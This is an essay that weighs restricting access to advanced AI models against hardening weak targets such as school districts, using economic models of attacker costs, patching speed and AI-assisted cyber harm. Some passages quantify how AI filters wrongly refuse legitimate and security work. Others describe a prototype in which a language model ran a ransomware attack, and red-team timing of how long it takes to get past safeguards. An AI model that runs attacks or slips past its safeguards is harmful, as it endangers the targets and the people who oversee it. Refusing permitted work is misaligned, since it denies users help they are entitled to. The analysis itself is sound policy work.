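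## What each strategy costs and how much risk it removes

Seven months without the best AI model would greatly hinder some attackers and make no difference to others, and the same is true of a second login step. Comparing the two strategies on one scale requires some economics, starting with the fact that most weak targets are not harmed in most years.

### Why most weak targets escape

Many internet users neglect basic precautions, yet attackers rob far fewer of them than they could in theory. In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley explain this by cost. An attack on many people has to make money on average, not just when it works. The name of somebody's dog may occasionally get an attacker into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

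In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, Herley (2016) divides attacks by how their costs grow with the number of victims. Sending twice as many phishing emails costs almost nothing extra, so attackers send them to everyone. An attack that takes work on each victim costs twice as much when the number of victims doubles. The attacker has to guess beforehand who will pay, and wrong guesses can make the attack unprofitable.

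Herley works out how good the guess must be. Let $d$ be the share of possible targets that are worth attacking, and $T$ the share of attacks that must succeed for the attacker to break even. The attacker needs some visible sign of a good target, and when $d$ is small the sign must satisfy

$$\frac{\text{how often good targets show the sign}}{\text{how often bad targets show it}} \ge \frac{T}{d}$$

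If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 has to succeed, the sign an attacker uses to pick targets must be about 500 times as common among good targets as among bad ones. For mammograms, after decades of refinement, the equivalent ratio is about 14.5. An attacker can still reach the required ratio by attacking only the most obvious prospects, but will then miss most of the good targets.

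Cheaper attacks relax the condition because fewer of them have to succeed. Suppose that one target in 10,000 would pay $20,000 and the rest nothing:

| Cost per attempt | Successes needed to break even | How much more common the sign must be |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 1 in 20 | 500 times |
| $50 | 1 in 400 | 25 times |
| $0.70 | 1 in about 29,000 | No sign needed |

The $50 figure comes from the October 2026 campaign. The $0.70 figure comes from *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) and covers only the language model's fees. *Ransomware 3.0* describes a laboratory prototype in which the model ran the attack. An attempt brings in $2 on average, so at $0.70 the attacker can try every target, including small schools that once would have had to look promising to be attacked.

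The last row is a limiting case, because attackers who break in don't necessarily make money. Herley points out that thieves could sell stolen bank passwords for only fractions of a penny per dollar in the account. People willing to pass the money on were scarce, and each was useful only once or twice. AI lowers the cost of moving stolen money much more slowly than the cost of breaking in.

The same reasoning applies to software with few users. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, calculate the value of an attack as

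$$\text{value} = \text{profit per victim} \times \text{number of victims} - \text{cost of finding the flaw and building the attack}$$

A program with 10,000 users is usually easier to attack than one with 10 million, but not 1,000 times easier, so criminals have concentrated on popular software. Say 500 school districts use the same program for lunch payments and a criminal could make $200 from each, or $100,000 in all. Nobody will bother if an expert needs $150,000 worth of time to build the attack, but somebody probably will if a model can do it for $5,000. An attack that fails 10% of the time loses only about 10% of its value, so the model doesn't have to be reliable.

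In May 2025, Carlini and colleagues judged models less capable than human experts at finding flaws. Mythos Preview has since made that judgement out of date, which strengthens their argument about obscure software.

### Whose effort counts

Protection often depends on several people, whose efforts can combine in different ways. *System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian, distinguishes three cases. In the first, a system is only as safe as its least careful member. Inside the school district, for example, one reused password can undo the care of all the other staff. In the second, safety depends on everybody's total effort. A botnet is closer to this case, because each secured camera slightly reduces its traffic. In the third, safety depends on the greatest single effort. For example, one good repair to a shared program can protect everybody who installs it. When safety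 is shared in these ways, people are tempted to leave the work to others.

Varian wasn't writing about AI, but his distinction shows a weakness of restriction, which is that keeping a capability from attackers depends on the least restrictive developer that has it. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) notes that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind acknowledge this in their safety policies, and that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem". If nine out of ten developers restrict a capability and the tenth publishes its model's weights, attackers can still get it. Securing nine out of ten cameras, however, still removes most of a botnet's traffic. Partial success therefore reduces risk much more in hardening than in restriction, at least against attacks on large numbers of separate targets.

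### How much a district should spend

In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb worked out how much a firm should spend on security if it cares only about its own losses. Let $L$ be the loss it expects in a year without further spending, that is, the chance of a breach times the damage. Each dollar of spending $z$ reduces the loss, but later dollars achieve less than earlier ones. With one of the curves they used, the firm's total cost is

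$$L e^{-kz} + z$$

where $k$ measures how well the spending works. The cost is lowest at $z^* = \ln(kL)/k$, provided that $kL$ is greater than 1. Otherwise the firm should spend nothing. As a share of the expected loss, the best amount is

$$\frac{z^*}{L} = \frac{\ln(kL)}{kL} \le \frac{1}{e} \approx 37\%$$

because $\ln(x)/x$ is never greater than $1/e$. If security spending works badly, the firm shouldn't buy much of it, and if it works very well, a small amount is enough. The 37% is a ceiling for the cases in between, and the best amount is often far lower.

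The ceiling depends on these smooth curves, but some measures are all or nothing. If a $90,000 system would remove a district's expected loss of $100,000, and nothing cheaper would reduce that loss at all, the district should buy it.

A bigger problem with the rule is that defenders who apply it to their own losses leave out harm to others. Suppose a breach would cost a school district $200,000 and families $1.8 million, and has a 5% chance of happening in a year. The district's own expected loss is $10,000, so under the rule it should spend no more than about $3,700. Counting the families' losses raises the expected loss to $100,000 and the limit to about $37,000. Spending $3,700 is therefore rational for the district but too little to account for the harm to families. The owner of a hijacked camera loses almost nothing, so the owner's limit is close to zero.

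The 37% rule also gives a rough test of subsidies. Under the FCC's pilot programme, a district with 6,000 pupils can spend up to $81,600 a year. Spending the full amount makes sense only if the expected loss, including the harm to families, is at least $222,000 a year. If the yearly chance of a breach is 5%, a breach would have to cost about $4.4 million. That figure may be right for files like those stolen in Minneapolis and much too high for a list of email addresses.

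AI companies face the same gap between private and total harm. If a company turns away customers it has doubts about, it loses their fees, while the benefit goes to schools it has no connection to. Publishing a model's weights brings a company more users, and the company bears almost none of the damage that attackers do with the model.

### Where blocked attackers go

Displacement reduces what hardening achieves, as in the well-documented case of payment cards. After British banks introduced cards with a chip and a PIN, fraud in shops fell, and so did the use of lost and stolen cards within the UK. *The Iterated Weakest Link* reports that criminals adapted faster than the banks had foreseen. They kept cloning British cards but withdrew the money from foreign cash machines that lacked the new protection, so a study of British shops alone would have overstated what the chip achieved.

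Under Herley's condition, however, hardening some targets leaves fewer worth attacking, so $d$ falls and good victims become harder to find. If $d$ drops to a tenth of its former level, the attacker's sign has to be ten times as good. Some attacks stop being profitable, which makes even people who did nothing safer. Herley suggests making the search harder still with decoys, such as fake bank accounts that waste criminals' time.

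The amount of displacement depends on what limits the attacker. The FortiGate attacker of February 2026 had limited time and skill, so giving up on one network freed time for the next. An attacker whose agents already try every gateway they can reach has nowhere new to send them, so blocking one attempt saves the attacker a few cents but doesn't put other targets at greater risk. AI could therefore increase the number of attacks while reducing displacement. But a gang that can negotiate with only ten victims a month will replace any victim it can't reach with another.

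No study seems to have measured displacement among schools or town governments, so any single figure for it is a guess. It could be anywhere from near zero to most of the harm prevented.

### What the patching models found

*Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022) uses a mathematical model of the race between patching and attack to test which step's speed matters most. According to a summary by CSET, the Georgetown University centre where Lohn and Jackson worked, the peak number of exposed vulnerabilities would fall by about 25% if owners installed patches five times as fast. If AI wrote both attacks and patches instantly, 30% more systems would be exposed on day 100 than without AI, because owners would still need time to install the patches.

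The summary also says that faster installation would cut the number of exposed computers on day 100 by "400 percent", which is impossible. It probably means that the number would fall to a quarter or a fifth. A rough calculation supports this reading. In Edwards's data, half of all machines still lack a patch after 175 days. If owners install it at a steady rate, 67% of machines lack it on day 100. At five times that rate, 14% do, about a fifth as many.

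The model dates from 2022, so it couldn't be tested then against AI models like Mythos Preview. But its order of importance still looks right after the Glasswing results, in which finding flaws far outpaced fixing them. *Vulnerabilities and exploits where are we headed* expects AI to make software much safer in the long run, but slow patching to leave people badly exposed for a while. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, Schneier suggests that AI could shorten that period by testing patches on digital twins, like those UPGRADE is building for hospitals.

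### Models of AI-assisted harm

More recent models, including nine by Murray and colleagues, put dollar figures on attacks. In those nine, AI clearly increases the number of ransomware attackers targeting small firms but barely increases the number targeting large ones. Successful attacks also increase much more at small firms. This fits the theory that obscurity no longer protects small firms when attacks become cheaper, though language models simulating experts supplied most of the estimates.

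Some inputs deserve more trust than others. The simulated experts' estimates of the chance of success at each step were on average within 6% of those from human experts. Their estimates of the numbers of attackers, attempts and dollars were up to 70% lower, and the humans disagreed widely among themselves on these numbers. Only nine of the 43 specialists the researchers approached took part. Attackers publish little about their failures, so even the figures for a world without AI are uncertain.

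Anterola and colleagues went on to compare different ways of releasing a model. They start from an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They divide this among ten kinds of attack, from phishing to strikes on whole countries, and estimate how much harm a model like Mythos Preview would add:

| Who can use the model | Extra harm per year |
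|---|---|
| Anybody, as an open-weight model | $135.8 billion |
| Anybody, through the company's servers | $67.9 billion |
| Anybody, with safety filters | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted users only | $0.32 billion |

The table favors vetting very strongly, but its rows follow almost directly from what Anterola and colleagues assume. They assume that open weights double the harm and that vetting lets through 0.1% of the harm from the least skilled attackers and 9% of the harm from states. They call these values uncited priors and say that independent audits should replace them.

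The larger problem is substitution, which the economic model does not explicitly include. Criminals who fail the vetting for Mythos Preview can still use a weaker AI model. By the same calculation, an earlier AI model that cannot complete a whole network attack would add $49.9 billion in harm. If such a model is freely available, restricting Mythos Preview saves only the difference, about $18 billion, rather than the nearly $68 billion implied by the table. This smaller saving is about 3% of the total harm with AI.

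Even the $18 billion is doubtful. It is based on an assumed 60% success rate for attackers using the model against larger companies, because Mythos Preview completed AISI's undefended test network in 6 of 10 attempts. When Anterola and colleagues instead multiply the chances of success at each step, they get 8.4%, which would lower the estimate to about $2.5 billion.

The model also assumes that AI doesn't help defenders. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from common attacks such as phishing, ordinary malware and ransomware against small firms, where Anterola and colleagues think defensive AI is most mature. If defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the harm from those attacks, the total would fall to $30.7 billion. The 73% is also an assumption, because it depends on how the researchers chose to divide the $500 billion. But if the true share is close to that, most of the extra harm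 comes from attacks that basic hardening can reduce and that weaker models can carry out.

### A worked comparison

None of these models puts hardening and restriction side by side. Two short formulas can do so:

$$\text{removed by restriction} = \text{reliance} \times (1 - \text{substitution}) \times \frac{\text{months in force}}{24}$$

$$\text{removed by hardening} = \text{coverage} \times \text{effectiveness} \times (1 - \text{displacement})$$

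The risk each strategy removes is measured as a share of all harm over two years. Reliance is the share of harm that attackers cause using the restricted model. Substitution is the fraction of that harm they would still cause with another model or ordinary tools. Coverage is the share of harm that falls on protected targets, and effectiveness is the fraction of that harm the protection stops.

All the inputs below are invented. The first column describes password attacks on schools, and the second describes attacks that need a new capability, such as building working exploits for an up-to-date browser.

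| | Password attacks on schools | Attacks needing a new capability |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | 30% | 90% |
| Substitution | 50% | 10% |
| Months in force | 8 | 8 |
| **Removed by restriction** | **5%** | **27%** |
| Coverage | 40% | 10% |
| Effectiveness | 60% | 50% |
| Displacement | 25% | 0% |
| **Removed by hardening** | **18%** | **5%** |

For the password attacks, restriction removes 0.3 × 0.5 × 8/24, or 5% of the harm, and hardening removes 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.75, or 18%. For the attacks that need a new capability, restriction removes 0.9 × 0.9 × 8/24, or 27%, and hardening removes 0.1 × 0.5 × 1, or 5%. Hardening's coverage is low in the second column because nobody can patch a flaw that only the attacker knows. General measures, such as keeping the pupil records on a separate network, still help somewhat.

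Together, the two strategies stop about 22% of the password attacks if they work independently. This is slightly less than the sum of their separate reductions, because either strategy alone would stop some of the same attacks.

Substitution is the hardest input to estimate. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring it in hours. Testers time how long it takes to get past a company's safeguards, including the time lost to banned accounts. The company then compares this with how long a beginner would work on an attack before giving up. If an attack takes 20 hours with unrestricted help and the safeguards add 30, they stop everybody who would spend at least 20 hours on it but less than 50.

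That holds only if the attacker has no easier way. If the attack takes 20 hours with the better model unguarded and 25 hours with a free open-weight model, safeguards on the better model can add only five hours, however good they are. They stop only people who would give up between hour 20 and hour 25. A company that tests its own safeguards but not the alternatives, however thoroughly, can't know what those safeguards achieve.

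### Changing one number at a time

Since the inputs are guesses, it matters which of them could reverse the result.

| Type of attack and change | Restriction | Hardening |
|---|---|---|
| **Passwords**, as above | 5% | 18% |
| Reliance rises from 30% to 100% | 17% | 18% |
| Substitution falls from 50% to 0% | 10% | 18% |
| Restriction lasts all 24 months | 15% | 18% |
| Displacement rises from 25% to 75% | 5% | 6% |
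| Coverage falls from 40% to 10% | 5% | 4.5% |
| **New capability**, as above | 27% | 5% |
| Reliance falls from 90% to 30% | 9% | 5% |
| Substitution rises from 10% to 80% | 6% | 5% |
| Restriction lasts 2 months | 7% | 5% |
| Coverage rises from 10% to 60% | 27% | 30% |

For password attacks, restriction removes less risk than hardening even if every attacker relies on the restricted model. It would remove more, 30% of the risk, if no attackers switched to another model and the restriction lasted the full two years.

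Hardening loses its lead most easily when coverage is low, as it has been in many real programmes. About 0.6% of eligible British organisations held a Cyber Essentials certificate in early 2024. At that coverage, the same login checks would remove less than 0.3% of the harm. The 40% coverage figure is also an average over the two years, so if coverage climbs steadily from zero to 40%, the average is 20% and hardening removes 9% of the harm. The argument for hardening weak targets therefore depends on a government or a supplier reaching them.

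For new capabilities, the length of the restriction matters most. The advantage disappears if a comparable open-weight model arrives within about six weeks.

### What defenders do with the time

The formulas treat the strategies as separate, but restriction can also raise coverage. Suppose selected defenders use the restricted model for eight months and fix enough shared software to raise coverage against the new attacks from 10% to 40%. In the remaining 16 months, hardening then removes 20% of the harm instead of 5%. That gain of 15 percentage points averages 10 points over the full two years, so the restriction removes 37% of the harm in total instead of 27%.

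Over four years, the direct effect of the restriction falls to 13.5%, because eight months is a smaller part of the period. The effect of the extra repairs that defenders made during the restriction rises to 12.5%, almost half of the restriction's total effect.

Restriction deserves credit for those repairs only if it made them happen sooner. If the same companies could have fixed the same flaws just as quickly with public models, the credit belongs to hardening. Extra time is also of little use where nobody is free to do repairs, so a delay helps the school district's two IT staff only if it comes with money or outside help.

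### Who pays

Few of the costs have a reliable price, but most of them clearly fall on somebody other than the people who choose the strategy.

| Cost | Who pays | Known size |
|---|---|---|
| Security products for schools | Districts and the FCC | Up to $13.60 per pupil a year in the pilot, with higher limits for the smallest |
| Shared alerts for local governments | The federal government until 2025, now mostly members | About $1,100 a year per public body |
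| Fixing open-source software | Volunteers and donors | $4 million in Anthropic's first donations, plus unpaid hours |
| Extra login steps and restarts | Staff and pupils | No published total |
| Refused and delayed requests | Honest users of AI | No published total |
| Switching off a model | All its customers | About 19 days for Fable 5 in June 2026 |
| Waiting for access | Defenders outside the selected group | About 200 organisations had access in June 2026, of hundreds of thousands that may need it |
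| Lost sales | AI companies | No published total |

Hardening looks expensive because its costs appear in public budgets. At $13.60 per pupil, the full package of products would cost about $267 million a year to protect 40% of the 49 million pupils in American public schools. If it removed 18% of the harm from attacks on schools, that harm would have to be at least $1.5 billion a year to justify the spending. Nobody has a good estimate of that harm. A second login step would cost far less than the full package and might achieve much of the benefit.

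The cost of restriction is easy to overlook because it is spread over so many people. Take the filter from the earlier example, which wrongly blocks 49,950 legitimate requests a day. If each refusal wastes ten minutes of work worth $60 an hour, the loss is about $500,000 a day, or $180 million a year. On these invented numbers, wasted time alone probably would not outweigh the benefit of restriction, since the loss is only 1% of the $18 billion that restriction might save, based on figures from Anterola and colleagues.

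Refusals could do more harm by preventing security work than by wasting researchers' time. If a refusal stops a researcher from confirming a flaw in software that a thousand hospitals use, the damage may come months later, and nobody will trace it to the refusal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes similar harm to countries that lose access to advanced models. Their companies become easier to attack and fall behind foreign competitors that can use the models for ordinary work.

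Money for school firewalls protects only the schools that get it, while a restriction on one AI model hinders attacks on every kind of target. Comparing the restriction's whole cost with its benefit to schools alone would therefore be unfair.

### Rare disasters

The average number of successful attacks is a reasonably good measure of the risk to schools, because attacks on schools are common and each does moderate damage. If 100,000 attempts a year each have a 1% chance of success, about 1,000 succeed. Cutting the attempts by three-quarters leaves about 250 successes, which is a great improvement but still a serious problem.

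Now suppose that 20 groups a year try to black out a region, again with a 1% chance each. The chance of at least one success is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. If restriction leaves only five groups able to try, the chance falls to about 5%. The case for nonproliferation rests largely on risks like this one. But if the restriction ends after eight months, the other 15 groups can try again, so the power companies need to have hardened their systems by then.

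The quantitative models are of little help here. Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI would add only about $10 million a year to the harm from attacks on critical infrastructure and whole countries. That figure is low because they assume that at most one in 500 of the extra attempts would succeed. But their figures for a world without AI look too high, because they include more than one $10 billion attack a year. NotPetya, the destructive 2017 malware that many consider the costliest cyberattack so far, is usually estimated to have cost that much. The model also has no category for more harmful attacks.

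Less sophisticated attackers can also cause disasters. In 2022 a ransomware campaign led Costa Rica to declare a national emergency, and *Sovereign by necessity?* cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses had quadrupled in size since 2017. But most of these losses are recoverable. An anonymous specialist in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, expected large attacks by AI agents that nobody could fully stop, but thought societies could probably recover if they prepared. Backups and spare equipment can shorten a blackout. They can't reverse the deaths of people in a hospital that has lost power, which is the best reason not to rely on recovery alone.

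This reasoning favours restriction most clearly for biological weapons. An engineered disease could keep spreading long after the attacker has stopped, and deaths can't be reversed the way lost data can be restored from a backup. Vaccines can work like a software patch, but people have to develop, manufacture and distribute them while the disease spreads. If even one successful attack is intolerable, a measure that prevents 18% of the harm on average isn't good enough.

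It is less clear how much AI adds to the biological danger. A cyberattack can take place entirely on computers, but a biological attacker also has to obtain materials, keep the agent stable and release it. Anterola and colleagues report that language models help most with choosing an agent and planning, and that the physical stages still hold attackers back. Automated laboratories and AI design tools are weakening those barriers. There have been almost no sophisticated biological attacks in modern times, so nobody can check an estimate against experience. Anterola and colleagues therefore gave no figure for the harm.

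Defenders can also stop an attacker at the physical stages without relying on any AI company. A supplier that screens its orders can refuse to make dangerous DNA no matter which AI model helped plan the attack, although some attackers might instead get a pathogen from a laboratory collection or from nature.
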